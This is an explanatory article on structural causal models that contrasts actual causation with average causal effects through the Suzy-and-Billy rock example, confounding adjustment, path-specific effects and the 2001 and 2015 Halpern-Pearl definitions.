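# Actual causation and average causal effects in structural causal models

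## Two kinds of causal question and the model used for both

Causal claims can be general, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", or about particular events, such as "David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year". Joseph Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) uses a similar pair of examples to distinguish the two. Claims about particular events are the subject of *actual causation*, which concerns whether an event that happened caused an outcome that also happened. For general claims, the most common measure is the *average causal effect*, the amount by which an outcome would change on average across a population if a variable had one value instead of another. Researchers now study both with the *structural causal model*, a set of variables with an equation for each modelled variable that determines its value from others.

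The two claims depend on different facts. Read as a claim about averages, the general claim is true if lung cancer would be more common in a population where everyone smoked than if nobody in it did, however many smokers die of something else. The claim about David depends on how his own cancer came about. If he smoked for thirty years but his tumour came from asbestos at work, his smoking did not cause it, even though smoking still causes lung cancer in general.

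Under what lawyers call the but-for test, the claim about David is true if he would not have got the cancer without smoking. The test gives the right answer in most everyday cases, but it fails when another cause would have produced the same effect anyway. Much of the literature on actual causation therefore discusses examples in which two people throw rocks at a bottle.

### What the two kinds are called

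Philosophers call the claim about David a claim of *token*, *singular* or *actual* causation, and the claim about smokers one of *type* or *general* causation. Legal scholars speak of individual and group causation, and abbreviate reasoning from the group to the individual as G2i. Statisticians study the *effects of causes* when they want to know what an intervention is likely to do, and the *causes of effects* when they want to know whether an earlier exposure caused an outcome that has already happened. John Stuart Mill made this distinction in 1843 and thought the effects of causes much easier to study. According to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), later writers mostly ignored this warning.

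*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a lawsuit that raised both questions. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer in the United States, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. To win, they had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused the diabetes of the individual women. The court held that they had not shown that Lipitor can cause diabetes at doses of 10, 20 or 40 milligrams, but it was willing to consider the claim for 80 milligrams. In the two test cases, it held that the plaintiffs could not establish that the drug was responsible, and Pfizer won.

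Dawid and Musio take one of the test cases, a woman they call Juanita, and put four questions about her:

- Forecasting: she has started on Lipitor. Is she likely to develop diabetes?
- Backcasting: she has diabetes. Did she take Lipitor?
- Decision: she is wondering whether to take it. What should she do?
- Attribution: she took it for three years and developed diabetes. Was that because of the Lipitor?

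Forecasting and backcasting are ordinary statistics. Decision is about the effects of causes, since Juanita has to compare her risk with the drug to her risk without it. Attribution is about the causes of effects. It is an unusual question because everybody agrees that she took the drug and that she fell ill, and the only uncertainty is whether the drug caused the illness. Bayes's theorem does not resolve this uncertainty. It gives only the backcasting answer, the probability that Juanita took Lipitor given that she fell ill, and she could have taken it without being harmed by it.

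The statisticians' terms do not exactly match the philosophers'. Juanita's decision is a question about the effects of causes, even though it concerns only one woman. It belongs with the general questions because the answer would come from forecasts for people like her, with and without the drug. Her attribution question is about a single history that has already happened.

There is one more distinction to draw before the mathematics, because structural models sit on a particular side of it. "The drought caused the famine" links two events. "How much I water my plant influences how tall it grows" links two quantities, each of which could have come out differently, and it would be true even if nothing notable ever happened to the plant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) crosses this difference with the one between tokens and types:

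| | Tokens | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Token causation: the drought caused the famine | Type causation: drowsy driving causes crashes |
| Variables | Token influence: how much I water my plant influences how tall it grows | Type influence: how much novocaine patients get affects how much pain they feel |

(The entry's own label for the top row is "constants", chosen to mark the contrast with variables.)

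Structural equations describe influence, the bottom row of the table, which differs from causation even in a single case, the left column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example in which Suzy throws a rock at a window and breaks it, while Billy stands next to her holding a rock and does nothing. Whether Billy throws influences whether the window breaks, since his rock would have broken it too. But his doing nothing did not cause the window to break. The model covers one place and one moment, with no generalization, yet its equations alone are not enough to identify the cause. That requires a further test that also uses the values the variables actually had.

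### The equations

From the 1970s, philosophers had separate theories for the two kinds of claim, according to the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). They analysed particular claims in terms of what would have happened without the cause, and general claims mostly in terms of conditional probabilities. Structural models now dominate the discussion of both. The idea goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s and to econometricians of the 1940s and 1950s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the usual modern form.

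*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) defines a model as two sets of variables, U and V, and a set of functions. The variables in U are *exogenous*, meaning that their values come from outside the model. The variables in V are *endogenous*, and each gets its value from the other variables through its own equation, of the form v_i = f_i(v, u).

The example that runs through everything below is a standard one, and Halpern takes it from the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. Five endogenous variables describe the story, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. ST and BT are for whether Suzy throws and whether Billy throws, SH and BH for whether each one's rock hits the bottle, and BS for whether the bottle shatters.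 Two exogenous variables, U_ST and U_BT, stand for whatever makes each of them throw or not throw. The equations are:

- ST = U_ST
- BT = U_BT
- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

The fourth equation encodes the story's timing, since it has Billy's rock hit only if he throws it and Suzy's has not already hit.

The equals sign here works in one direction only. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, compare it to an assignment in a programming language. SH = ST means that Suzy's throwing determines whether her rock hits, but not the reverse. If a passer-by caught the rock in mid-air, she would still have thrown it. Halpern and Pearl also treat each equation as a separate mechanism that something outside the model could change without changing the others. Philosophers call this substantive assumption modularity, and Nancy Cartwright has argued against it.

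A *context* is one full assignment of values to the exogenous variables. The rock story has four contexts: both Suzy and Billy throw, only Suzy throws, only Billy throws, or neither throws. In an *acyclic* model, the only kind needed here, the variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. Given a context, solving the equations in that order gives every variable a single value. A model with cycles may not have a unique solution. For example, the equations Y = X + Z and X = Y − Z have infinitely many solutions for X and Y when Z is 10.

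The context determines the value of every other variable only because the equations are deterministic. Halpern and Pearl ensure this by including in the exogenous variables whatever is needed to make the rest deterministic, such as how dry the wood is in a model of a forest fire. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) use probabilistic mechanisms in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, and note that in such models "the context" and "the factual world" no longer coincide.

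### Changing one equation

An *intervention*, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves the other equations as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models uses the example of a gas grill, where the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the knob on high, the igniter pressed and a piece of meat on the grill, the meat comes out well done. Now suppose someone sets the flame to low by some outside means, such as pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. In the model, Flame = 1 (low) replaces the equation for the flame, and the meat comes out rare. The knob setting and gas level stay the same, because an intervention changes only what lies downstream of it. In a randomized trial, researchers aim to do the same by letting a coin toss replace whatever usually decides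 who gets the drug.

A *counterfactual* is the value a variable would have had in the same context under an intervention. Pearl writes Y_x(u) for the value of Y in context u after the equation for X is replaced by X = x. In the philosopher David Lewis's older theory, a counterfactual depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which X = x, so evaluating it requires a ranking of worlds by similarity. Structural causal models use equations instead of this ranking. Two people who agree on the model and the context will agree on the counterfactual, and if they disagree, they can at least look for the equation they disagree about.

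People rarely know the whole context, though. For that situation Pearl gives a procedure in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. It needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution over contexts. Let Suzy throw with probability 0.5 and Billy with probability 0.9, independently of each other. (One can think of these as frequencies over many afternoons, or as somebody's uncertainty about a single afternoon.) The four contexts then have these probabilities:

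| Context | Probability | Bottle shatters? |
|---|---|---|
| Both throw | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | Yes |
| Only Suzy throws | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | Yes |
| Only Billy throws | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | Yes |
| Neither throws | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | No |

Say that someone walks past later, finds the bottle in pieces, and wonders whether it would have broken if Suzy had not thrown.

1. Update beliefs about the context (abduction). The broken bottle rules out the context in which neither threw. The other three have a total probability of 0.95, so dividing each by 0.95 gives about 0.474 for both, 0.053 for Suzy alone and 0.474 for Billy alone.
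2. Change one equation (action). Replace ST = U_ST with ST = 0. Everything else stays, including the updated beliefs about U_ST and U_BT.
3. Recompute (prediction). Solve the changed equations in each remaining context. Where both threw, Billy's rock now hits and the bottle breaks. Where Suzy threw alone, nothing hits it. Where Billy threw alone, it breaks as before. The probability that the bottle would still have broken is 0.45/0.95 + 0.45/0.95, or about 0.947.

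The order of the steps matters. If the passer-by changed the equation before taking account of the broken bottle, they would conclude that Billy certainly threw, since without Suzy's throw only he could have broken it. That is a correct answer to a different question. Pearl illustrates the difference with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because they hold fixed that Kennedy is dead. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", because there they leave open whether Kennedy dies. With the bottle, "if Suzy didn't throw, Billy did" has probability 1, while "if Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have broken anyway" has probability 0.947, because on some afternoons Suzy threw alone.

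### One afternoon, solved twice

As Halpern tells the story, we know the context, in which both throw, so the abduction step is unnecessary. We only need to solve the equations twice, once as they stand and once under do(ST=0).

| Variable | Equation | As it happened | Under do(ST=0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST | U_ST | 1 | 0 (by intervention) |
| BT | U_BT | 1 | 1 |
| SH | ST | 1 | 0 |
| BH | BT and not SH | 0 | 1 |
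| BS | SH or BH | 1 | 1 |

U_ST is still 1 in the right-hand column because the intervention overrides whatever moved Suzy to throw without removing it. Her rock no longer hits, so Billy's does, and the bottle still breaks. In the notation above, BS_{ST=0}(u) = 1. The two rows above the bottom row differ between the columns, which shows that the bottle broke by a different route. The but-for test cannot detect this because it uses only the bottom row, which is the same in both columns. The main problem for a definition of actual cause is how to use those middle rows to get the verdict that Suzy broke the bottle.

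The example is still the standard one. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five variables and two exogenous ones to introduce an algorithm that finds every actual cause of an outcome. Its terminology differs only in minor ways: a context is an "environment", and a model together with a context is a "setting". Its definition of a model also includes a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which Halpern's does not. The added distribution is a fair clue to what each causal question needs, since the paper does not use it to decide whether Suzy's throw was a cause.

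Halpern and Pearl find causes using a model that already contains causal relations. This may look circular, but they reply that they are not trying to reduce causation to something else. The equations hold general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, and the task is to use that knowledge to determine whether arson caused the fire on a particular day. Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026) object in *From Type to Token* that in practice the framework is built around distributions and treats the individual as one anonymous case to average over. They propose a formalism that starts from the individual, but grant that the ordinary model can express an effect for a single case. With the context fixed at u, this effect is Y_x(u) − Y_x'(u), where x and x' are the two values being compared.

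For Suzy's throw, on the afternoon when both throw, that difference is 1 − 1 = 0. So moving from a population to one of its members does not turn the average question into the question of who broke the bottle. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) makes the same point in a more abstract setting: asking about a causal effect on a specific outcome in the situation actually observed is still different from asking about actual causation.

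To answer the average question, we solve the equations in all four contexts and weight the results by the contexts' probabilities, which are 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05. Billy's throw has the larger average effect. To answer the particular question, we use the same equations but only the context that actually occurred, so the probabilities don't matter. If both threw this afternoon and Suzy's rock reached the bottle first, then Suzy broke the bottle, whether Billy throws nine times out of ten or had never thrown a rock before.

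## How a structural model gives an average causal effect

The average causal effect of X on Y is E[Y | do(X=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0)]. E stands for expected value, the mean of a variable over all contexts, with each context weighted by its probability. When Y can only be 0 or 1, as with the bottle, its expected value is the probability that it is 1.

To get Suzy's effect, we set ST to 1, solve the other equations in all four contexts, and add up the probabilities of the contexts in which the bottle breaks. Then we repeat this with ST set to 0 and subtract the second total from the first. We compute Billy's effect the same way, using BT instead of ST. In the table, the names of the contexts describe what the two would do if nobody intervened, and the columns headed "do" give the value of BS.

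| Context | Probability | do(ST=1) | do(ST=0) | Suzy's effect | do(BT=1) | do(BT=0) | Billy's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both throw | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Suzy throws | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Billy throws | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither throws | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 1 | 0.9 | **0.1** | 1 | 0.5 | **0.5** |

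The bottle always breaks if Suzy or Billy throws, so each one's effect is the probability that the other does not throw. Suzy's effect is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and Billy's is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Suzy's effect therefore depends on how often Billy throws. If he threw on one afternoon in ten instead of nine, her effect would rise to 0.9, although all five equations would be the same.

### Estimating the effect without the equations

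People who want an average effect seldom have or need a full set of equations. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, imagines having a headache and deciding whether to take two aspirins. The decision requires two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one with the aspirin and one without. The average causal effect is the difference between their means, though one could also compare variances or other features. A structural equation would supply both distributions, but it would also imply something about how this same headache would have gone under the other choice, which does not matter for the decision. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the main frameworks, notes that Dawid's approach uses no counterfactuals.

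A randomized trial estimates the two distributions directly. Someone could toss a coin each afternoon to decide whether Suzy throws, and count the broken bottles. Over many afternoons, the bottle would break every time she threw and about 90% of the time when she did not. The experimenter would not need to know whose rock arrives first or that Billy exists, and leaving SH and BH out of the model would not change either distribution.

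The coin works because it has no connection with Billy or anything else that affects the bottle, so both sets of afternoons have roughly the same mix of background conditions. *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, by the philosopher Naftali Weinberger, gives an example with exercise and heart disease. Suppose that more than half an hour of exercise a day lowers the risk by 0.2 for the quarter of the population with a family history of heart disease, and by 0.1 for everyone else. The average reduction is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.125. Researchers with a random sample and no confounding would get this figure, apart from sampling error, without asking about family history.

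### Adjusting for a confounder

When a coin toss does not decide who gets a treatment, the people who get it may differ from those who do not. A low barometer reading predicts a storm, but forcing the reading down does not cause one, because air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. Air pressure is a *confounder*, which in the simplest case is a common cause of the two variables under study. When there is a confounder, P(Y | X=x), the probability of Y among cases where X happens to be x, can differ from P(Y | do(X=x)).

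Suppose 1,000 patients have the same disease, half with severe cases and half with mild ones. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Of whom recover | Untreated | Of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (0.5) | 100 | 30 (0.3) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (0.9) | 400 | 280 (0.7) |
| All | 500 | 290 (0.58) | 500 | 310 (0.62) |

The recovery rate is 0.58 among treated patients and 0.62 among untreated ones, a difference of −0.04. But among both severe and mild patients, the rate is 0.2 higher for those who were treated. The treated patients do worse overall only because most of them were severely ill before treatment.

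If severity is the only confounder, the *adjustment formula* recovers the effect from these records:

P(Y=y | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=y | X=x, Z=z) × P(Z=z)

Here X is treatment, Y is recovery and Z is severity, and the sum runs over the values of Z. If doctors treated everyone, the proportion of patients who recover would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70. If they treated nobody, it would be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.50. The average causal effect is the difference, +0.20.

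The raw comparison uses the same four recovery rates as the formula but weights them by the share of severe and mild patients within each treatment group. Of the treated patients, 80% were severe, so their overall recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58. The formula instead uses the share of severe patients in the whole population, because severity no longer influences who gets the drug under an intervention.

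Reversals like this one are instances of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes an imaginary country where most smokers live in rural areas and city pollution causes more lung cancer than smoking does. Smokers there could have less lung cancer than non-smokers, even though smoking raises the risk in both the city and the countryside.

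The records alone do not show which variables to adjust for. Suppose that the doctors had assigned the drug at random, and that "severe" described each patient a week later, after the drug had made many of them severely ill. We should then make no adjustment, because the drug would affect recovery partly by making patients severely ill. Its effect on recovery, calculated from the same table, would be −0.04.

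To choose between these readings, researchers need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow into each variable from every other variable in its equation. The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how strong each dependence is or whether it is positive or negative. Researchers can apply Pearl's *back-door criterion* to the graph to find sets of variables that are safe to adjust for. A set meets the criterion if it contains no effects of X and blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X.

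Adjusting for more variables can introduce bias. In Weinberger's example, good food and a good view each make a restaurant in a town popular. Among popular restaurants the two will be negatively correlated, even if neither affects the other, because a popular place with a poor view probably has good food. A researcher who looked only at popular restaurants would introduce this bias.

Sometimes no adjustment is possible, for instance when nobody has measured a common cause of exercise and heart disease. Pearl's *do-calculus*, a set of rules for turning expressions with "do" into ordinary probabilities, covers more complicated graphs. *Supplement to Causal Models* (Hitchcock 2018) reports that Huang and Valtorta, and independently Shpitser and Pearl, proved in 2006 that the do-calculus is complete. So if the rules cannot express an effect in terms of observed probabilities, the graph and those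 probabilities do not determine it, and researchers need an experiment or further assumptions.

### Effects within subgroups

The drug in the example helps severe and mild patients equally, but effects usually differ between groups. The National Supported Work programme, an American employment scheme, had a large positive effect on women, a significant one on men who had been addicts, and almost none on young people. The effect was small and highly variable for men with criminal records. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) cites these results, which the programme's evaluators published in 1980, to show why researchers look beyond the average.

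The average effect in a subgroup, called the *conditional average treatment effect*, is E[Y_1 − Y_0 | Z=z], where Y_1 and Y_0 are a person's outcomes with and without the treatment, and z is a value of some measured characteristic such as age or sex. A simple rule for using it to make decisions is to treat everyone in the subgroups where the effect is positive, once costs and harms are included. But as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out, people who share every measured characteristic may still respond differently, so the effect is only an average even in a very narrow subgroup.

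Philosophers once argued over whether causal claims could rest on such averages. Nancy Cartwright proposed in 1979 that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context, and Ellery Eells held a similar view. John Dupré objected in 1984 with the example of a very rare imaginary gene that makes smoking protect its carriers from lung cancer. Under Cartwright's requirement, smoking would then not cause lung cancer in the population as a whole, but it is hard to believe that anyone who discovered the gene would stop saying that it did. Dupré proposed that a cause need only raise the probability of its effect in a weighted average of the contexts, which is what a randomized trial measures.

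Eells replied in 1987 that the average effect is "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". The usual explanation is that he wanted causal laws, which should not depend on how common background factors are. Suzy's effect does depend on this, since it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as Billy throws less often.

Weinberger thinks that Eells conflated two problems. Eells wanted agreement across contexts partly to protect against spurious correlations, but adjusting for confounders does this without requiring the effect to be the same for everyone. Weinberger seems right about confounding, but an average effect does not give Eells the laws he wanted, because it is a fact about one population. Predicting what will happen in a different population requires knowing how the effect varies with the background and how common each background is there.

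### Net effects and effects along one path

In 1976 the philosopher Germund Hesslow described a cause that can both raise and lower the risk of the same outcome. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, a blood clot in a vessel, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. These two effects could cancel out, leaving women who take the pill with exactly the same risk of thrombosis as women who do not.

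Some invented figures show how. Suppose that 40% of women in a population would become pregnant without the pill and none with it, that nothing confounds any of the relationships, and that the cases of thrombosis per 10,000 women are as follows:

| | Not pregnant | Pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| No pill | 1 | 6 |
| Pill | 3 | 8 |

If no woman took the pill, there would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 cases per 10,000. If all of them took it, none would be pregnant and there would again be 3 cases per 10,000. The *net* or total effect, which is the average causal effect defined above, is therefore zero. But the pill triples the risk for a woman who cannot become pregnant, so it would be odd to tell her that it has no effect on her risk.

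Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines effects along separate paths by combining two counterfactuals. Here M is pregnancy, and M_0 and M_1 are whether a woman would be pregnant without and with the pill. The *natural direct effect* compares her risk without the pill to her risk if she took it but her pregnancy status stayed at M_0. In the population that gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5 cases, 2 more than before. The *natural indirect effect* compares her risk without the pill to her risk if she still didn't take it but her pregnancy status changed to M_1. That gives 1 case, 2 fewer than before, so the two effects cancel.

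The direct and indirect effects do not always sum to the total effect. If the pill were especially dangerous during pregnancy, with 11 cases in the bottom right cell instead of 8, the direct effect would be 3.2 and the indirect effect would still be −2. Their sum would be 1.2, but the total effect would still be zero because no woman on the pill is pregnant. Pearl proves that the total effect of starting the pill always equals the direct effect of starting it minus the indirect effect of stopping it. Here the indirect effect of stopping is also 3.2, so the total effect is 3.2 − 3.2 = 0.

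A trial of the pill is usually not enough to determine path-specific effects. The natural direct effect depends on a woman's risk if she took the pill but had the pregnancy status she would have had without it, and the same woman can't be in both arms of a trial. Pearl shows that data can still determine the average under further assumptions about confounding, which the invented figures satisfy. He suggests that the direct effect is attractive partly because it reflects a stable biological relationship, whereas the net effect changes with anything that affects women's chances of pregnancy, such as marital status.

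Weinberger argues in *Path-Specific Effects* that the pill in Hesslow's case could have a positive effect along one path and a negative effect along the other, even in a population of women who were alike in every relevant way. On this view, explaining the case by dividing the women into those whom the pill harms and those whom it protects confuses subgroup effects, which compare different people, with path-specific effects, which compare different ways that the same person's outcome could have come about.

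### Woodward's definition of influence

Before measuring the size of an average effect, one can ask whether one type of variable influences another at all. The philosopher James Woodward has proposed a definition for this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, X directly influences Y, relative to a set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold every other variable in the set at some value.

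When the two paths cancel, the pill passes this test. If we hold pregnancy at "no", switching from no pill to the pill raises the risk from 1 to 3. The pill is therefore a direct cause of thrombosis, but it is not a *total* cause, because intervening on the pill alone does not change the risk. Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this distinction to explain why it seems right both to call such a variable a cause and to deny that it is one.

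The definition depends on what counts as an intervention. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set four conditions for an intervention I on X with respect to Y:

- I alone determines the value of X.
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X also causes I.
- I does not change any other causes of Y, except those on the route from I through X to Y.

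A trial without a placebo can break the second condition. If patients recover because they were given a pill, and would have recovered after any pill, then handing out the drug changes the outcome even though the drug itself does nothing. The conditions use causal notions, and Woodward, like Halpern and Pearl, does not try to reduce causation to non-causal terms. He adds that applying the conditions requires no information about whether X causes Y, the relationship in question.

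In the rock example, both throws directly influence the bottle relative to the set containing only ST, BT and BS. If we hold Billy's throw at 0, varying Suzy's changes whether the bottle shatters, and if we hold Suzy's at 0, varying Billy's does too. The test uses no probabilities, and its result is the same for both throws.

### What the average leaves out

Suzy breaks the bottle whenever she throws, which is on half of the afternoons. Billy breaks it only when he throws and she does not, which is on 45% of afternoons. So Suzy breaks more bottles than Billy, but her average effect is a fifth of his.

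Most of this comes from the afternoons when both throw. Her rock shatters the bottle each time, but these afternoons add nothing to her average because Billy would have broken it anyway. The afternoons when neither throws add 0.05 to both averages, although no bottle breaks. An average causal effect measures how often an action would change the outcome, not how often it brings the outcome about.

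The average of 0.1 also doesn't show which afternoons were affected. In this model, on 10% of afternoons the bottle breaks if Suzy throws and not otherwise, and on the rest her throw has no effect. The average would be the same if her throw broke the bottle on 20% of afternoons and prevented it from breaking on another 10%. *Causal quartets* (2023) illustrates this with sets of four graphs that have the same average effect but very different patterns of individual effects. Even complete data from a trial can fit models that imply different effects for individuals.

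If we know which afternoon we are asking about, that uncertainty goes away, but the difficulty about the route remains. On an afternoon when both throw, Suzy's throw resembles Hesslow's pill. It sends her rock into the bottle, but it also stops Billy's rock from hitting. The two paths cancel, so her effect that afternoon is zero, the same as Billy's, although his rock hit nothing.

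## How a structural model tests whether an event was an actual cause

A structural model makes the but-for test exact. X = x is a *but-for cause* of an outcome in a given context if both happened and the outcome does not happen under do(X=x') for some other value x'. If only Suzy throws, her throw passes this test, because setting ST to 0 leaves the bottle intact. If both people throw, neither throw passes, because the other person's rock would break the bottle anyway. If only but-for causes counted as causes, neither throw would have caused the bottle to break.

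Philosophers call this *preemption*, where one event brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced. It also matters in court. Halpern and Pearl describe two fires advancing towards a house, where fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. They expect many juries to call fire A the actual cause, even if fire B would certainly have destroyed the house.

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but run it while holding some other variables fixed. The main difficulty is deciding which variables we may fix, and at what values. They published one definition in 2001 and a revised one in 2005, and Halpern published a third in 2015. *Counterfactual Spaces* describes these definitions as still the most influential account of actual causation. The 2015 version is the simplest, and it makes the other two easier to follow.

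### The 2015 definition

In Halpern's 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ in a given model and context if it meets three conditions. X can be one variable or several, and φ can be any statement about the endogenous variables, such as BS = 1.

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in this context.
- AC2: There is a set W of other endogenous variables, with actual values w in this context, and an alternative value x' for X, such that φ is false under do(X=x', W=w).
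- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller set of variables taken from X also satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 restricts causes and effects to things that happened. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause of the fire.

AC2, the main condition, extends the but-for test by letting us hold any of the other variables at their actual values while we change X. We may not set them to values they did not have. If we hold none of them fixed, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that is a but-for cause is also an actual cause.

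Halpern calls the triple (W, w, x') a *witness*, where W is the set of variables we hold fixed, w gives their values, and x' is the alternative value of the cause. One witness is enough to satisfy AC2, so to show that something was not a cause, we have to rule out every possible witness.

Halpern bases the restriction to actual values on how people argue about the bottle. To explain why Suzy broke it and Billy did not, we point out that her rock hit it and his did not. Both are facts about what actually happened, and AC2 lets us use only such facts.

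### The verdict on Suzy and Billy

When both throw, the values are ST = 1, BT = 1, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. Each throw meets AC1, and meets AC3 because it is a single event. To test AC2, we set one throw to 0, hold some of the other variables at their actual values, and see whether the bottle still breaks. Holding the other person's throw at 1 makes no difference, because it would be 1 anyway. That leaves four choices, and the table gives the value of BS for each.

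| What we hold | BS under do(ST=0) | BS under do(BT=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| BH = 0 | **0** | 1 |
| SH = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SH = 1 and BH = 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bottle survives only if Suzy does not throw and we hold BH at 0, because then SH is also 0 and nothing hits the bottle. So Suzy's throw is an actual cause, and its witness is BH held at 0, with ST = 0 as the alternative. Billy's throw has no witness. Nothing he does affects Suzy's rock, so SH is 1 in every row of his column and the bottle always breaks.

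By the same reasoning, Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, SH = 1, is a cause. The two throws together are not a cause, because although setting both to 0 saves the bottle and so satisfies AC2, Suzy's throw satisfies AC2 on its own. AC3 therefore excludes the pair, which prevents Billy's throw from counting as part of a joint cause.

In the witness for Suzy's throw, she does not throw, Billy throws with perfect aim, and nothing gets in the way, yet his rock does not hit. The equation for BH rules this out, so we can get this outcome only by overriding that equation. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, and using this witness in AC2 does not imply otherwise.

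Holding BH at 0 blocks the path by which Suzy's throw prevents Billy's rock from hitting the bottle. The only remaining path runs through her own rock, and along it her throw changes BS from 0 to 1. This resembles the direct effect of the birth control pill, but in a single context rather than averaged over a population.

### When each of two events is enough

Some cases have a backup but no preemption. Halpern compares two versions of a story in which lightning strikes a dry forest, an arsonist drops a lit match in it, and the forest burns down. Let L, MD and FF stand for the lightning, the dropped match and the forest fire. In the *conjunctive* version, the forest burns only if both happen, so FF = L and MD. In the *disjunctive* version, either is enough, so FF = L or MD.

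The conjunctive fire would not occur if either the lightning or the match were absent. Each is therefore a but-for cause and hence an actual cause, which shows that an outcome can have more than one actual cause.

In the disjunctive fire, the forest still burns if we set L to 0, because the match is enough to start the fire. The only other variable we could hold fixed is MD, and the forest still burns if we hold it at its actual value of 1. So the lightning is not a cause, and by the same argument neither is the match. If we set both to 0, there is no fire, and the pair is minimal because neither event satisfies AC2 alone. Under the 2015 definition, the cause is therefore "L = 1 and MD = 1". Halpern calls the lightning and the match each *part of a cause*.

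This is *overdetermination*: two events each suffice for the outcome and neither cuts off the other. With the bottle, the model contained a variable recording that Billy's rock never hit, and holding that variable revealed Suzy's contribution. The fire model contains no record of either process failing. (A rock model with only the two throws and the bottle would have the same form as this fire, and could not separate Suzy from Billy.)

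Halpern's version denies that the lightning caused the fire, which may seem wrong. He grants that calling each event a cause is arguably an advantage of the earlier versions, but answers that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense. Unlike the earlier versions, his also gives different results for the conjunctive and disjunctive fires.

### The 2001 version and its sufficiency clause

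In 2001, Halpern and Pearl had already considered holding variables only at their actual values, but they thought that some genuine causes would show up only under a wider range of tests. In one of their examples, two arsonists each drop a match, and either match alone would burn down the whole forest. They wanted to count each match as a cause, but the fire depends on one match only if we suppose, contrary to fact, that the other arsonist never dropped his.

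The 2001 version therefore lets us set the variables in W to any values. This is too permissive on its own. If we set BT to 0, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw counts as a cause, as we want. But if we set ST to 0, the bottle breaks only if Billy throws, so his throw would count as a cause too.

To exclude Billy, Halpern and Pearl added a condition that the cause must be sufficient for the outcome. They divide the endogenous variables into W, which we may set freely, and Z, which contains X and everything else. Informally, Z is the active process that leads from the cause to the outcome. AC2 then has two clauses, in which w' stands for the values we choose for W:

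- AC2(a): φ is false under do(X=x', W=w').
- AC2(b): φ is true under do(X=x, W=w', Z'=z*) for every subset Z' of Z, where z* gives the actual values of the variables in Z'.

Clause (a) is the but-for test under the chosen settings. Clause (b) requires the outcome to happen under those same settings once we return the cause to its actual value. The outcome must still happen if we then return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

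Billy's throw passes (a) if we put ST in W and set it to 0, but it then fails (b). With BT = 1 and ST = 0, his rock hits and the bottle breaks. However, BH belongs to Z, and when we return it to its actual value of 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives. The other ways of dividing up the variables fail too.

Suzy's throw passes both clauses with BT set to 0. Once we restore her throw, her rock hits, and returning SH to 1 or BH to 0 changes nothing. The fact that Billy's rock did not hit decides the case in both the 2001 and 2015 versions. We use it in the 2015 version to show that Suzy's throw was a cause, and in the 2001 version to show that Billy's was not.

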